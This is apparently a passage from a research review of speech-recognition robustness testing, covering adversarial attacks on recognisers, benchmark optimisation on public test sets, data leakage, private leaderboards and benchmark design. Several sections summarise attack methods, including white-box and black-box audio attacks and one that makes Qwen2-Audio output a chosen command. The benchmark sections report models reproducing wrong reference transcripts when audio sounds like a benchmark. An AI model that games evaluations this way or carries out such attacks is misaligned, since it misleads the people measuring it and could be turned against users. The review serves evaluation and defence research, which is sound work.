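Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, provide the clearest comparison of random noise with attacks. They scaled 1,000 clean LibriSpeech recordings to a peak of 1, then added either random noise or a white-box attack, changing no sample by more than a fixed limit.

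| Largest change to a sample | Whisper base, random (WER, %) | Whisper base, attack (WER, %) | wav2vec 2.0 base, random (WER, %) | wav2vec 2.0 base, attack (WER, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 38.5 | 3.9 | 10.1 |
| 0.005 | 5.5 | 76.8 | 4.0 | 17.4 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 82.1 | 4.4 | 23.2 |
| 0.02 | 6.1 | 95.5 | 5.2 | 34.1 |

At a limit of 0.01, random noise raises Whisper's WER by less than half a point, while the attack raises it by 77 points. The sound quality is nearly the same, with PESQ scores of 2.23 for the random noise and 2.16 for the attack. The errors therefore come from the pattern of the noise rather than the amount. The attack combines thousands of tiny changes that all push the recogniser towards a mistake, whereas random changes have no consistent effect on the output.

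The random-noise results also don't show that Whisper base is much more vulnerable to adversarial attacks than wav2vec 2.0 base. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) likewise reports that, although Whisper copes well with random noise and unfamiliar recordings, attacks at SNRs of 35 to 45 dB can dramatically degrade its transcripts or make it output a sentence the attacker chose.

The suite's own rankings are weaker evidence that ordinary and adversarial robustness are unrelated. Six of the models in its main comparison have complete attack results on both datasets. On LibriSpeech, the correlation between their rankings on ordinary perturbations and on utterance-specific attacks is 0.60, so models that rank higher on one tend to rank higher on the other. On TED-LIUM, the correlation is −0.37. Both figures are rough because they rest on only six models, but the apparent trade-off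 again depends on TED-LIUM.

### Weak attacks and flattering scores

A noise test at 10 dB measures a recogniser's WER under that condition directly, whereas an adversarial attack test measures only the errors that one search found, and a better search could find more. The WER under any given attack is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case WER, and a recogniser can score well because the attack was weak.

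Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, tested an attack on live speech that uses only the start of an utterance to predict what comes next. At an SNR of 20 dB, it raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0 large from 2.05% to 35.6%. With no processing delay, it did more harm than projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard search method, even though PGD had the whole recording and the correct transcript. An attacker with more information should be able to do at least as well, so the PGD result can't have been the worst case. The suite's utterance-specific attack also uses PGD, so its WERDs could be too low as well, possibly by different amounts for different models.

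An attack's search for a damaging perturbation sometimes fails because of a numerical problem in the model. Schwarzer and colleagues attacked four denoisers, programs that clean up speech before a person or a recogniser receives it, and one of them, Full-SubNet+, appeared much more robust than the rest. The search uses gradients, which measure how much and in which direction each small change to the audio affects the output. In Full-SubNet+ the gradients often reached 10³⁰ or more, too large for the search to work. Schwarzer and colleagues don't count this as real protection, because other attack methods can get round it.

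Olivier and Raj found that the ranking of recognisers can also reverse from one attack to another. The table shows five of their seven models, which were all trained on LibriSpeech. LSTMs are an older kind of neural network than Transformers. The black-box attack is untargeted, with an average SNR of 20 dB. The targeted attack is white-box and searches for the least noise that makes the model output a chosen sentence, so a lower SNR means the model was harder to attack.

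| Model | Clean WER (%) | WER under black-box attack (%) | Targeted success (%) | SNR of targeted attack (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, encoder-decoder | 5.0 | 25.5 | 66 | 14 |
| LSTM, CTC | 6.2 | 24.3 | 91 | 23 |
| Transformer, encoder-decoder | 4.1 | 21.6 | 100 | 37 |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.9 | 20.6 | 100 | 40 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 2.9 | 11.1 | 100 | 32 |

The black-box attack makes the two LSTMs look the least robust, but they resist the targeted attack best. Someone who ran only the black-box attack would choose wav2vec 2.0 large, which the targeted attack defeats every time with little noise. The two computationally intensive attacks covered only 100 recordings, but the small sample can't explain differences this large. Olivier and Raj warn that the results of some attacks are "not to be blindly trusted" and recommend testing new models with several.

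Defences make the problem worse. Prescott and colleagues passed attacked speech through neural codecs, which compress and rebuild the audio, before recognition. At a limit of 0.01, one codec appeared to cut Whisper base's WER from 82.1% to 8.7%, even under a standard attack designed to account for the codec. An attack that modelled the codec's compression more closely generally did much more damage and largely removed the advantage of the compression settings that had looked best. A benchmark using the standard attack would have overstated the protection and perhaps led users to choose the wrong setting.

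### Shared test files and closed systems

Every model receives the same recordings in the rest of the suite, but anyone adding a new recogniser has to search for adversarial attacks again, which can be slow. Prescott and colleagues halved their sample for the attacks that took a codec into account, and Schwarzer and colleagues allowed about an hour on a powerful graphics processor for each attack on a recording of five or ten seconds.

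Distributing one fixed set of attacked recordings would be easier but would mostly measure how similar each model is to the one the attacks were designed for. Żelasko and colleagues found that attacks transferred only to a limited extent between two recognisers. In Neekhara and colleagues' experiment, a slightly louder version of the perturbation designed for DeepSpeech succeeded on 88% of recordings with DeepSpeech and 63% with a recogniser based on WaveNet, which has a different design.

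Attacks transfer much better between closely related models. Olivier and Raj computed perturbations on the pretrained wav2vec 2.0 base encoder, before any training to transcribe. At 20 dB, a recogniser built from this encoder had a WER of 96.4%, while wav2vec 2.0 large had 10.0% and the Transformer encoder-decoder 8.4%. A benchmark using those files would have ranked the wav2vec 2.0 base recogniser last only because it shared an encoder with the source of the attack. Models still share encoders; Qwen2-Audio, for example, uses the one from Whisper large-v3.

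Closed commercial systems are harder to test because white-box attacks need the model's weights. The Open ASR Leaderboard can compare open and closed recognisers by sending them the same audio, but researchers can test the closed ones only with black-box or transferred attacks. In Olivier and Raj's experiment, the black-box attack added between 7 and 20 points to the WER at 20 dB, much less than the best white-box attacks add. A table that combined white-box scores for open models with black-box scores for closed ones would therefore make the closed models look more robust just because their weights are secret.

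Running the same black-box attack on every system would be fairer, and newer attacks may make that test more informative. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tests a black-box attack on Whisper-family and self-supervised recognisers in English and Mandarin, and reports consistently high error rates even for models with defences. Even so, testing every system with one attack would only measure their robustness to that attack, and wouldn't show how they compare in the worst case.

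Many speech language models can act on speech as well as transcribe it, which also raises the question of what to count as a failure. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) tests whether one perturbation can make Qwen2-Audio output a chosen command on three datasets that the attack has not used before. It counts the attack as successful only if the transcript matches the command exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and spacing. A transcript with one wrong word therefore counts as a failed attack, even if the user's own words have disappeared. WERD has the opposite limitation, since it can give the same score to meaningless text and a dangerous command.

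### Playback in a room

Most of these evaluations add the perturbation directly to a digital file. To fool a smart speaker, an attacker has to play the sound through a loudspeaker, and the room and microphone alter it. Because an attack depends on many small, precise changes, a little echo can ruin it.

In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) attacked Google's Lingvo recogniser with targeted perturbations masked by louder parts of the speech. All 1,000 attacks produced the chosen sentence without room effects, but this kind of attack never succeeded in simulated rooms. Listeners reported noise in 23% of the attacked recordings and 19% of the clean ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

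They then designed perturbations for rooms, with a mirror-image simulator like the one behind *RIR-Mega*.

| Type of attack | Success in simulated rooms (%) | Listeners who heard noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, not designed for rooms | 0 | 23 |
| Designed for rooms | 63–65 | 100 |
| Designed for rooms and partly hidden | 50 | 83 |

The listening figure for the first type comes from a separate study, whose listeners were more likely to hear noise in clean recordings, so the comparison if anything understates the increase in audibility. Even the attacks designed for rooms did not fully work when played through a real loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone.

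More recent attacks work better in simulated playback. Schwarzer and colleagues made three of four denoisers produce badly degraded speech in simulated rooms, and confirmed the result using room impulse responses recorded in real rooms. They had to relax their limit on how audible the perturbation could be, which caused slight crackling. Their attacks only had to make speech unintelligible, which is easier than producing a chosen sentence. They did not test a complete playback chain, where loudspeaker distortion, automatic gain control and compression could weaken the perturbation.

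Playback is therefore a good reason not to treat a digital attack score as a measure of the risk to a smart speaker. Playback matters much less for services that caption uploaded videos or transcribe audio files, because an attacker can send them the altered file directly.

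## Whether public test recordings still measure robustness

Benchmark optimisation means score gains that come from features specific to a benchmark rather than from better transcription in general. For example, if the sound of a recording reveals which transcript a test expects, a recogniser can learn to use that cue to lower its error rate. An attacker also searches for details in the audio that affect the error rate, but does so to raise it.

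Both ways of testing robustness use public recordings. The Open ASR Leaderboard computes its default average on public test sets, which anyone can download with their reference transcripts. Most perturbation suites, including the one by Shah and colleagues, degrade the same recordings but keep the speaker, sentence and reference transcript unchanged.

There is now good evidence that several leading open models score better on one public test set, VoxPopuli, than the accuracy of their transcription warrants. The gain is probably less than a percentage point, so public recordings can still separate good recognisers from poor ones, but they are unreliable for ranking the leading models.

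### Wrong references, silenced numbers and spellings

Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, tested 11 open models on cases where the audio contradicts the reference transcript, lacks part of it or does not determine the spelling. They work at Hume AI, which has an interest in the result because it runs a private benchmark, but they have published their code.

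Their main test uses mistakes in VoxPopuli's English references. To find them, they had four accurate models transcribe the test clips and flagged every place where all four agreed with each other but not with the reference. This produced 1,113 likely errors, affecting 745 clips (40% of the total) and about 3% of the reference words. Human annotators had independently corrected part of the set, and 93% of the errors flagged in that part are also among their corrections. In one clip, a speaker mentions "more than one thousand six hundred amendments" but the reference has "more than 1 amendments". Four of the 11 models wrote "1" or "one".

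The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model reproduced the wrong reference. The second column gives the rate after the researchers appended eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the same clips. The last column gives the rate on European Parliament speeches from June 2026, after every model's training had ended.

| Model | VoxPopuli test | Conversation appended | New speeches |
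|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 6 | 12 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 23 | 5 | 15 |
| Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 21 | 20 | 12 |
| Higgs Audio v3 8B | 21 | 3 | 17 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19 | 5 | 19 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Moonshine Streaming | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

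The top six models in the table also have the six lowest WERs on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%. They reproduced 18% to 30% of the reference errors, while every model with a WER of 6.5% or above reproduced at most 10%. The rates were higher on the errors that human annotators found, at 52% for Cohere Transcribe and 8% for Whisper. The models ranked in almost the same order, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of the four models.

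In another test, Lebryk and colleagues silenced the numbers in recordings and counted how often a model still wrote the right one. On LibriSpeech, the rate reached about 40% for the top models. Some numbers are easy to guess from the sentence, so comparing the results with those for other voices is more informative. When a new parliamentary voice read the same VoxPopuli sentences, Cohere Transcribe and Canary-Qwen recovered significantly fewer silenced numbers than from the original recordings. The other models showed no clear difference.

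The spelling test uses words that have two spellings but sound the same. VoxPopuli's references always have "Mr" and LibriSpeech's have "Mister", while LibriSpeech contains both "anyone" and the older "any one". For each spelling, a model matches the reference at some rate, and its switch rate is the lower of the two. A model that always uses one spelling scores 0%, and one that guesses scores at most about 50%. Six of the 11 models did significantly better than 50% on "Mr" and "Mister", and eight beat 50% on "anyone" and "any one".

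Spelling is the weakest evidence of the three. A model may write "any one" because the sentence sounds old-fashioned, and the leaderboard's text normaliser removes many spelling differences before scoring. The test mainly shows that a model can tell datasets apart, which it would need to do before it could follow each dataset's conventions.

In July, Ayllon and colleagues reported an earlier round of these tests, which flagged overlapping but different sets of models. A model that passes one test may therefore still fail another.

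### What triggers the behaviour

When conversation is appended to a VoxPopuli clip, the share of reproduced errors falls to 6% or less for five of the top six models, even though the speech in the clip is exactly the same. Appending another VoxPopuli clip instead left the share unchanged, so the extra length isn't the reason. These models can evidently transcribe what the speaker said, but they depart from it when the rest of the recording sounds like the benchmark. This is the best evidence that they aren't just better at tidying up parliamentary speech, as VoxPopuli's transcribers did.

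A speaker's voice also affects whether models reproduce errors in the reference transcripts. VoxPopuli's references often leave out a speaker's opening "Thank you". In one example from Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird's *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, six of the 11 models also left it out. Five did so with a synthetic copy of the same speaker's voice, but only Phi-4 did with a copy of a new parliamentary speaker's voice, and none did with a generic synthetic voice. When a generic voice read the passages containing several hundred flagged errors, Cohere Transcribe, Canary-Qwen, Granite and Parakeet each reproduced less than 2% of the errors.

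On average, the top six models reproduced 22% of the errors in the VoxPopuli test's reference transcripts and 14% of those in the new speeches, while the average for the other five rose from 5% to 11%. The gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 4, as one would expect if most of it came from familiarity with the benchmark. But Phi-4's rate didn't fall, and Whisper, Voxtral and Kimi-Audio had higher rates on the new speeches, which they could not have trained on. Some agreement with a wrong reference must therefore have other causes, such as words that are hard to hear or a tendency to tidy up speech. The new speeches also contain different errors, which may be harder to avoid.

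It isn't clear how the models acquired the behaviour. Speaker overlap doesn't explain it. In the Hugging Face version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training portion, but the top six models reproduced 22% of the errors for those speakers and 26% for the rest. Lebryk and colleagues suggest three other possible explanations: leaked test data, memorisation, and developers picking whichever version of a model scores best on the benchmark. Most of the models with high rates had trained on less than a million hours of audio, compared with 40 million for Qwen3-ASR, but the models differ in too many other ways to conclude that the amount of data is the cause.

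Sometimes a system scores well on a public test because it was trained on that test. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) quotes a description of a published system that lists the "All Swiss German Dialects Test Set" among the system's training data. Another system, with a WER of 12.1% on a different Swiss German test, did not train on the test sentences, but about half of its 1,033 hours of training audio came from the group that made the test and was transcribed under the same conventions. This is ordinary practice, but it can lower the WER without making the system better for people who write Swiss German differently.

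### The size of the gain

Mistakes affect about 3% of the reference words in VoxPopuli, and a model avoids roughly one counted error each time it reproduces a mistake. Reproducing 18% to 30% of them therefore lowers WER by about 0.5 to 0.9 points, as a rough estimate from the published figures. The top six models lead the rest by at least 0.7 points, so this could account for much of the gap.

A 0.9-point gain on VoxPopuli lowers a model's average error rate across eight test sets by 0.11 points. That is tiny compared with the difference between a good recogniser and a bad one, but it equals the gap between first and second place on the leaderboard in October 2025. The estimate covers only incorrect reference transcripts in one dataset. If a model has also memorised correct transcripts, these tests would mostly fail to detect this, and the full gain would be larger.

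Reproducing errors from the reference transcripts also makes a model's output less accurate. Lebryk and colleagues found a pattern in the internal activity of Cohere Transcribe, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet that distinguishes benchmark-like audio from other audio. Removing it from a single encoder layer cut the reproduced errors by more than 80%. Across the four models where this worked at least partly, word error rate rose against the original references but fell by 25% to 40% against the corrected ones.

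### What familiarity does to WERD

Because WERD is the difference between two scores, one might expect any unfair advantage to cancel out. It does only if the perturbation leaves the advantage intact:

measured WERD = true WERD + gain on clean speech − gain on noisy speech

Suppose a recogniser's true WER is 6% on clean speech and 12% with noise, but earlier exposure to the recordings lowers its measured clean WER to 3%.

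| Case | Clean WER (%) | Noisy WER (%) | WERD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True performance | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Noise removes the familiarity | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Familiarity persists in noise | 3 | 9 | 6 |

If noise removes the familiarity, the recogniser looks less robust than it is. Another recogniser without that advantage, with true WERs of 7% on clean speech and 14% on noisy speech, would have a WERD of 7 and rank as more robust, although it makes more errors in both conditions and loses more accuracy to noise. If the familiarity persists under noise, WERD is correct but both WERs are three points too low. A developer who relied on the noisy score would expect 9% errors on users' recordings and get 12%.

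Adding noise makes some models reproduce far fewer of the errors in reference transcripts, but others continue to reproduce them. Lebryk and colleagues repeated the test of wrong references with noise added at 10 dB, and again with reverberation from a measured room with an RT60 of about half a second. With noise, the share of errors reproduced fell from 22% to 3% for Canary-Qwen, from 17% to 4% for Parakeet and from 20% to 7% for Higgs Audio. Cohere Transcribe stayed at 29% with noise and reproduced 26% with reverberation. Granite and Phi-4 also continued to reproduce errors under both conditions.

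Noise at this level hardly changed the models' overall WERs, so poorer recognition doesn't explain why Canary-Qwen reproduced fewer of the errors. By the same rough arithmetic as before, the drop from 22% to 3% would add an error of about 0.6 points to its WERD on VoxPopuli. That is small compared with the damage from heavy noise or a bad room, but NVIDIA's two newer models lost at most a quarter of a point to 10 dB noise on LibriSpeech, less than half the size of that error. Because noise affects the behaviour in some models and not in others, no single correction would fix a published WERD ranking.

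### Test sentences in the training text

Speech language models may also have seen test sentences in the text used to train their decoders. LibriSpeech's audiobooks come from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, and many Common Voice sentences come from Wikipedia. Both are standard sources of training text. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues, 2025) found 6,873 of LibriSpeech's 11,126 validation and test sentences (about 62%) and 10,388 of Common Voice's 32,796 English ones (about 32%) in the Pile, a widely used text collection.

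The presence of LibriSpeech evaluation sentences in a language model's training text doesn't show that they help the model. Existing language models predicted the leaked sentences slightly better than the others, but so did simple models trained on neither group, so the leaked sentences may just be easier. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained pairs of language models from scratch, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models in each pair differed only in whether their training text included 82 books containing LibriSpeech evaluation sentences. Those trained with the books consistently gave the leaked sentences a higher probability. In a separate check, 82 books from LibriSpeech's training portion had much less effect, so training on more old books doesn't explain the difference.

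They then connected the largest models to a speech encoder and trained the combined systems to transcribe. The table shows WERs in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| LibriSpeech portion | Leaked sentences, unexposed model | Leaked sentences, exposed model | Other sentences, unexposed model | Other sentences, exposed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, "clean" | 3.59 | 3.77 | 3.28 | 2.77 |
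| Validation, "other" | 6.51 | 5.93 | 7.39 | 7.01 |
| Test, "clean" | 3.94 | 3.50 | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Test, "other" | 6.85 | 6.97 | 6.88 | 6.89 |

If the recognisers had benefited from the leak, the exposed model should have improved mainly on the leaked sentences. Averaged over the four portions, its WER was 0.18 points lower on the leaked sentences and 0.31 points lower on the others. So the leak made the sentences more probable without measurably improving recognition, presumably because clear audio is already enough to identify most words.

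This is reassuring about leaked text, within limits. The language models were trained on only 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far fewer than commercial ones, and stayed fixed while a small connecting network was trained to transcribe. The memorisation effect was strongest in the largest model. Tseng and colleagues also didn't add noise, and a decoder relies more on which words are likely when the audio is unclear. If leaked text helped only in noise, it would lower the error rate on noisy audio and make WERD too small, the opposite of the error that Canary-Qwen's results suggest.

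### The leaderboard's private recordings

Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that a listed model never trained on a test set, but they rely on two safeguards. Each track has several datasets, so a suspiciously good score on one should stand out. Each track also includes a dataset whose licence forbids commercial use, which should deter companies from training on it. Neither safeguard would catch a model that gains a little on every dataset. In the tests on VoxPopuli, six leading models shared a gain, so none of them stands out.

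In May 2026, Hugging Face expanded its speech recognition leaderboard with recordings that developers can't download. The data suppliers Appen and DataoceanAI provided 11 sets with about 30 hours of read and conversational English in American, Australian, British, Canadian and Indian accents. The leaderboard shows only broad averages, such as those for conversation or for non-American accents, so that nobody can tune a model to one supplier or accent.

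The private recordings changed the order somewhat. According to Appen (2026), Zoom's Scribe v1 rose from fourth to first when the private recordings were included in the average, and Granite Speech 4.1 2B fell from first to second. On the private recordings alone, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B led with a WER of 8.46%. It had been joint fifth in short-form English in March.

Appen, which sells speech data, interprets the ranking changes as a sign that some models' public scores overstate how well they generalise. That may be right and fits the finding that a smaller Qwen3-ASR model reproduced few reference errors. But the private sets also contain more accents and a different mix of read and conversational speech, and adding any new dataset can reorder models with scores this close. A private score measures how well a model does on recordings it probably hasn't seen, but it isn't enough to determine whether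 the model fell in the ranking because of benchmark optimisation, Indian accents or casual speech, especially when the leaderboard withholds the result for each set.

Private data can favour some developers as well. In a comment on the announcement, Wei Chu, a researcher at the speech company Olewave, objected that both suppliers sell training data to developers of speech recognisers. Hugging Face had asked the suppliers not to sell the private test recordings, but it accepts that similar ones could help a model. It therefore gives the two suppliers equal weight and leaves the private data out of the default average. This protects the main ranking from the suppliers' influence, but developers who want first place still have reason to optimise for the public sets.

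### Secrecy and reproducibility

Outsiders have no way to find mistakes in private test data. Gündüz met this limit with the private Turkish recordings. Lebryk and colleagues could find the wrong references in VoxPopuli, silence the numbers and add noise only because its recordings and transcripts are public. Private audio also doesn't stay completely secret when evaluators test commercial systems that run on their developers' servers, because the evaluators have to send the audio to those servers.

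Correcting the transcripts of public test sets solves part of the problem and keeps the data public. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, released corrected transcripts for VoxPopuli and Earnings-22, so a model that repeats an error from the old transcripts is now marked wrong. Correction can't help when a model has memorised transcripts that were already right. The company also dropped AMI's distant-microphone recordings because correcting their transcripts would have required too many judgement calls. Half the weight in its score goes to a private set of 469 recordings, about four hours of speech addressed to voice agents. This makes the score harder to game, but the private set is small and nobody else can inspect it.

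The Open ASR Leaderboard still uses both kinds of data. One of its tabs now reports reproduced VoxPopuli errors and spelling switches for every model. The test of exact values that Zhong and Bezzam announced in December is public, including the scoring code and the weights of the model that judges the answers, so anyone can rerun it.

The Indian English and Hindi sets that Bezzam and colleagues introduced each have a public and a private portion, with no speakers in common. Outsiders can check the public portion for errors in the reference transcripts, and a model that does much better on it than on the private portion deserves suspicion. One model's gap means little by itself, because the portions may differ in difficulty. It becomes informative when most models score similarly on both portions and a few do not.

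## What a comprehensive robustness benchmark should include

A comprehensive benchmark needs real recordings, because simulations leave out much of what people do when they speak. It also needs controlled degradation, because it is rarely clear which factor caused an error in a real recording. Some of the data should be private, to discourage developers from tuning their systems to the test. Designers then have to decide which conditions to cover, how severe to make them and how to report the results.

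### Conditions to cover

Three existing suites have complementary strengths: Speech Robust Bench (Shah et al.), WildASR (Tay et al.), and Voices-in-the-Wild-Bench, the 5,000 English and Mandarin clips released with *Mega-ASR* (Xie et al.).

| Condition | Speech Robust Bench | WildASR | Voices-in-the-Wild-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | White noise, everyday sounds and music, at four levels | Only in gaps between stretches of speech | Real and simulated |
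| Rooms | Simulated and measured rooms; single echoes | Simulated, three RT60s | Real and simulated |
| Distance | Real meetings and dinner parties | Simulated, 4 to 16 metres | Real and simulated |
| Codecs | None; only resampling and filters | G.711 and GSM | None; only resampling and filters |
| Clipping | As a side effect of high gain | One level | Real and simulated |
| Dropouts | None | None | Real and simulated |
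| Overlapping speech | Added voices; natural overlap in real gatherings | None | Only as background noise |
| Accents | English and Spanish | English and Chinese | No separate test |
| Age groups | None | Children and older adults, in English and Chinese | None |
| Languages | English and Spanish; some French and German | English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, including mixed speech | English and Mandarin |
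| Compound effects | Only in real recordings | None | Real and simulated |
| Attacks | Two kinds | None | None |

Every condition appears in at least one of the three suites, but the suites use different speakers, sentences, severity levels and text normalisation, so a recogniser's score for codecs in one isn't comparable with its score for dropouts in another. A new benchmark should apply all the simulated conditions to the same source recordings.

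Codecs and dropouts are easy to add because a program can apply them to existing speech, but covering more age groups and accents requires new recordings. Tay and colleagues found enough suitable English speech for only 300 clips of children and 300 of older adults, and they left Japanese and Korean out of these tests because good recordings are scarce. Overlapping speech also needs a scoring rule that specifies whether the recogniser should transcribe both speakers and in what order their words should appear.

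Many users will never encounter some of these conditions, which is a good reason not to require them all. A reasonable compromise is for every developer to run a fixed core of common conditions, with optional modules for the rest.

### Local conditions: Amharic phone calls

Even a broad core will miss some local problems. Marilign, Molero and colleagues (2026), in *TeleASR-Amharic*, built a test for customer-service calls in Amharic after several recognisers did badly on recordings from the operator Ethio Telecom. They couldn't release those recordings, which contain names, phone numbers and account details, so eight people recorded scripted support dialogues on smartphones in a studio, producing 30.6 hours of speech. The researchers then used software to imitate faults they had found in the real calls.

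The harshest version simulates a poor 2G line. It lowers the sampling rate to 8 kHz, keeps only the frequencies between 400 and 2,500 Hz, compresses the volume range, and adds distortion, heavy noise and a 50 Hz electrical hum. It also silences the speech one to three times, for 50 to 200 milliseconds each. Speech Robust Bench has filters and noise but no hum or dropouts, and it applies its simulated changes one at a time.

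Ethio-ASR-Amharic, the existing model with the best average, had a WER of 40.57% on the clean studio recordings. On the same recordings, the WER rose to 49.29% over a simulated 4G voice line and roughly doubled to 79.36% over the 2G line. The paper's headline increase, from 23% to 79%, overstates the effect of the phone line because the 23% comes from a different collection of read speech.

Meta's OmniASR-LLM-7B did better on the clean studio speech, with a WER of 31.59%, but its WER on the 4G line was 84.33%. An operator that chose a recogniser by its clean score would therefore get one that fails on ordinary calls.

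The "distant / low-volume" condition adds almost nothing. It reduces the volume by 15 dB without adding echo or noise, and Ethio-ASR-Amharic's WER on it is 40.59%, practically the same as on clean speech. It still counts as much in the overall average as the 2G line. Designers should try each condition on several recognisers before including it, and name it after what it changes.

Marilign and colleagues also used the test to improve a model. They added more training data and simulated phone faults in 10% of the training recordings, and the WER on the 2G line fell from 79.4% to 60.7%. The gain on real calls could be smaller, because similar software produced the training and test faults. Xie and colleagues' model has the same advantage on Voices-in-the-Wild-Bench, because it was trained on the seven effects that the benchmark tests. A benchmark should therefore keep some noises, rooms and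 processing methods out of its public training tools.

Local modules also have weaknesses. This one has only eight speakers, who represent two regional varieties of Amharic, and its simulated lines lack the artefacts of real mobile codecs. An operator could privately test whether recognisers rank in the same order on the simulated lines as on a sample of real calls, then publish the ranking without the recordings.

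### Matched recordings and severity levels

Each simulated condition should have a clean version of the same recording, scored with the same text normaliser. This requires only one extra pass through the clean recordings. Accents and age groups can't be matched exactly, because the speakers in each group are different. The nearest substitute is to have each group read the same sentences and record them on the same equipment.

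Perturbation levels should range from barely noticeable to the point where people can no longer understand the speech. Beyond that point, a high error rate is weak evidence that a recogniser is worse than a listener. WildASR's listening test gives only an overall average, and Speech Robust Bench has no listening test, even though its strongest low-pass filter removes everything above 500 Hz.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) alone is a poor guide to difficulty. On NOIZEUS at 0 dB SNR, Qwen3-ASR had a WER of 16.1% with airport noise and 29.3% with car noise. A benchmark could instead set the level of each kind of noise by how well people understand speech in it, for example where listeners get 2%, 5% and 10% of the words wrong.

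The listening test would be affordable. Covering 25 kinds of degradation at four levels each, with 50 clips per level, would take 5,000 clips, or about ten hours of audio. Three listeners per clip would produce 15,000 short transcripts.

The human limit can be disputed because it varies with a listener's hearing and knowledge of the language, and because some users may want a machine that outperforms people. The benchmark can keep a few harder levels for those users but should report them separately.

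Benchmarks should report word error rate (WER) as a curve across signal-to-noise ratios, because testing at a single ratio can miss a large difference between models. In NVIDIA's tests with music and noise, Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 and Canary-1B-v2 had similar WERs at 0 dB but very different ones at −5 dB. If WER changes linearly between those two levels, Parakeet reaches 10% at about −3.5 dB and Canary at about −1.7 dB.

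The estimates are rough because nothing was measured between 0 and −5 dB, where the curves bend. Additional levels are most useful in that range, while another measurement at 50 dB would add almost no information about either model.

### The worst tenth of recordings

An average error rate can hide a few very bad transcripts. Suppose recogniser A gets 10% of the words wrong in every clip, while recogniser B transcribes 88 out of 100 equally long clips perfectly and gets 83% of the words wrong in the other 12. Both have a WER of about 10%. The 90th-percentile error (P90), the error rate that nine clips in ten don't exceed, is 10% for A and 83% for B.

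Tay and colleagues plot P90 against the strength of a degradation. When they increased the reverberation of read speech for Qwen2-Audio, P90 rose faster than the overall error rate, and the differences between clips widened. They use an algorithm to find the "elbow", the level at which P90 starts to climb faster, and suggest that a voice agent could decline to transcribe speech degraded beyond that level.

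P90 takes almost no extra work to compute, since the scoring program already compares every clip with its reference. The elbow is harder to use because it marks a change in slope and doesn't show whether the error rate is acceptable. A recogniser with a very high P90 at every level might have no elbow. Tay and colleagues also tested only three RT60s besides the clean speech, which is too few to locate the elbow precisely. A fixed limit, such as the longest RT60 at which P90 stays below 30%, would be easier to compare.

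P90 also depends on clip length, because one error in a five-word clip is a 20% word error rate. A benchmark should therefore compare recognisers' P90s only on the same clips. P90 can also miss a failure that affects fewer than one clip in ten. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which Whisper's hallucination rate was only 1%, but 40% of the hallucinations contained violent or harmful content.

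### Hallucinated text

An invented sentence can score a lower WER than an empty transcript. On one faint, distant recording, Xie and colleagues found that Qwen3-ASR returned nothing and had a WER of 100%, while Gemini 3 Pro produced fluent text unrelated to the speech and had a WER of 86.1%. The empty transcript would be safer for many uses, because a user can see that the transcription failed.

Atwany and colleagues therefore propose the hallucination error rate (HER):

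HER = 100% × clips with a hallucination / all clips

GPT-4o mini, a language model, is given the reference transcript, the recogniser's output and a few examples, and classifies each output as a hallucination, another kind of error or correct. The hallucination error rate (HER) is the percentage of outputs classified as hallucinations. On conversational speech from the SLUE-VoxCeleb dataset, a wav2vec 2.0 model and SeamlessM4T large had almost equal word error rates (WERs), at 43.4% and 44.0%, but SeamlessM4T hallucinated in nearly four times as many clips, with an HER of 23.5% compared with 6.2%.

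The type of speech matters too. Whisper large-v3 had similar WERs on medical conversations (19.2%) and recordings of court proceedings (18.8%), but its HER was 4.5% on the medical conversations and 15.4% on the court recordings.

Tay and colleagues use HER for short, cut-off and mixed-language speech. The table shows their results for Chinese speech mixed with English. The mixed error rate counts Chinese characters and English words together.

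| System | Mixed error rate (%) | HER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 | 33.7 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 21.9 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 12.3 | 8.9 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 12.0 | 10.9 |
| Scribe v1 | 10.2 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.2 | 3.7 |

Nova 2's HER is about twice its mixed error rate, but the two aren't directly comparable because HER counts clips and mixed error rate counts characters and words. A single invented phrase can make a whole clip count towards HER. Comparing each metric across systems is more informative. Nova 2's mixed error rate is about 1.5 times that of GPT-4o Transcribe, while its HER is almost six times GPT-4o Transcribe's.

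Conversely, on very short Japanese utterances, Whisper large-v3 had a character error rate of 154.1% but an HER of only 9.4%, probably because a few very long outputs contributed most of the errors.

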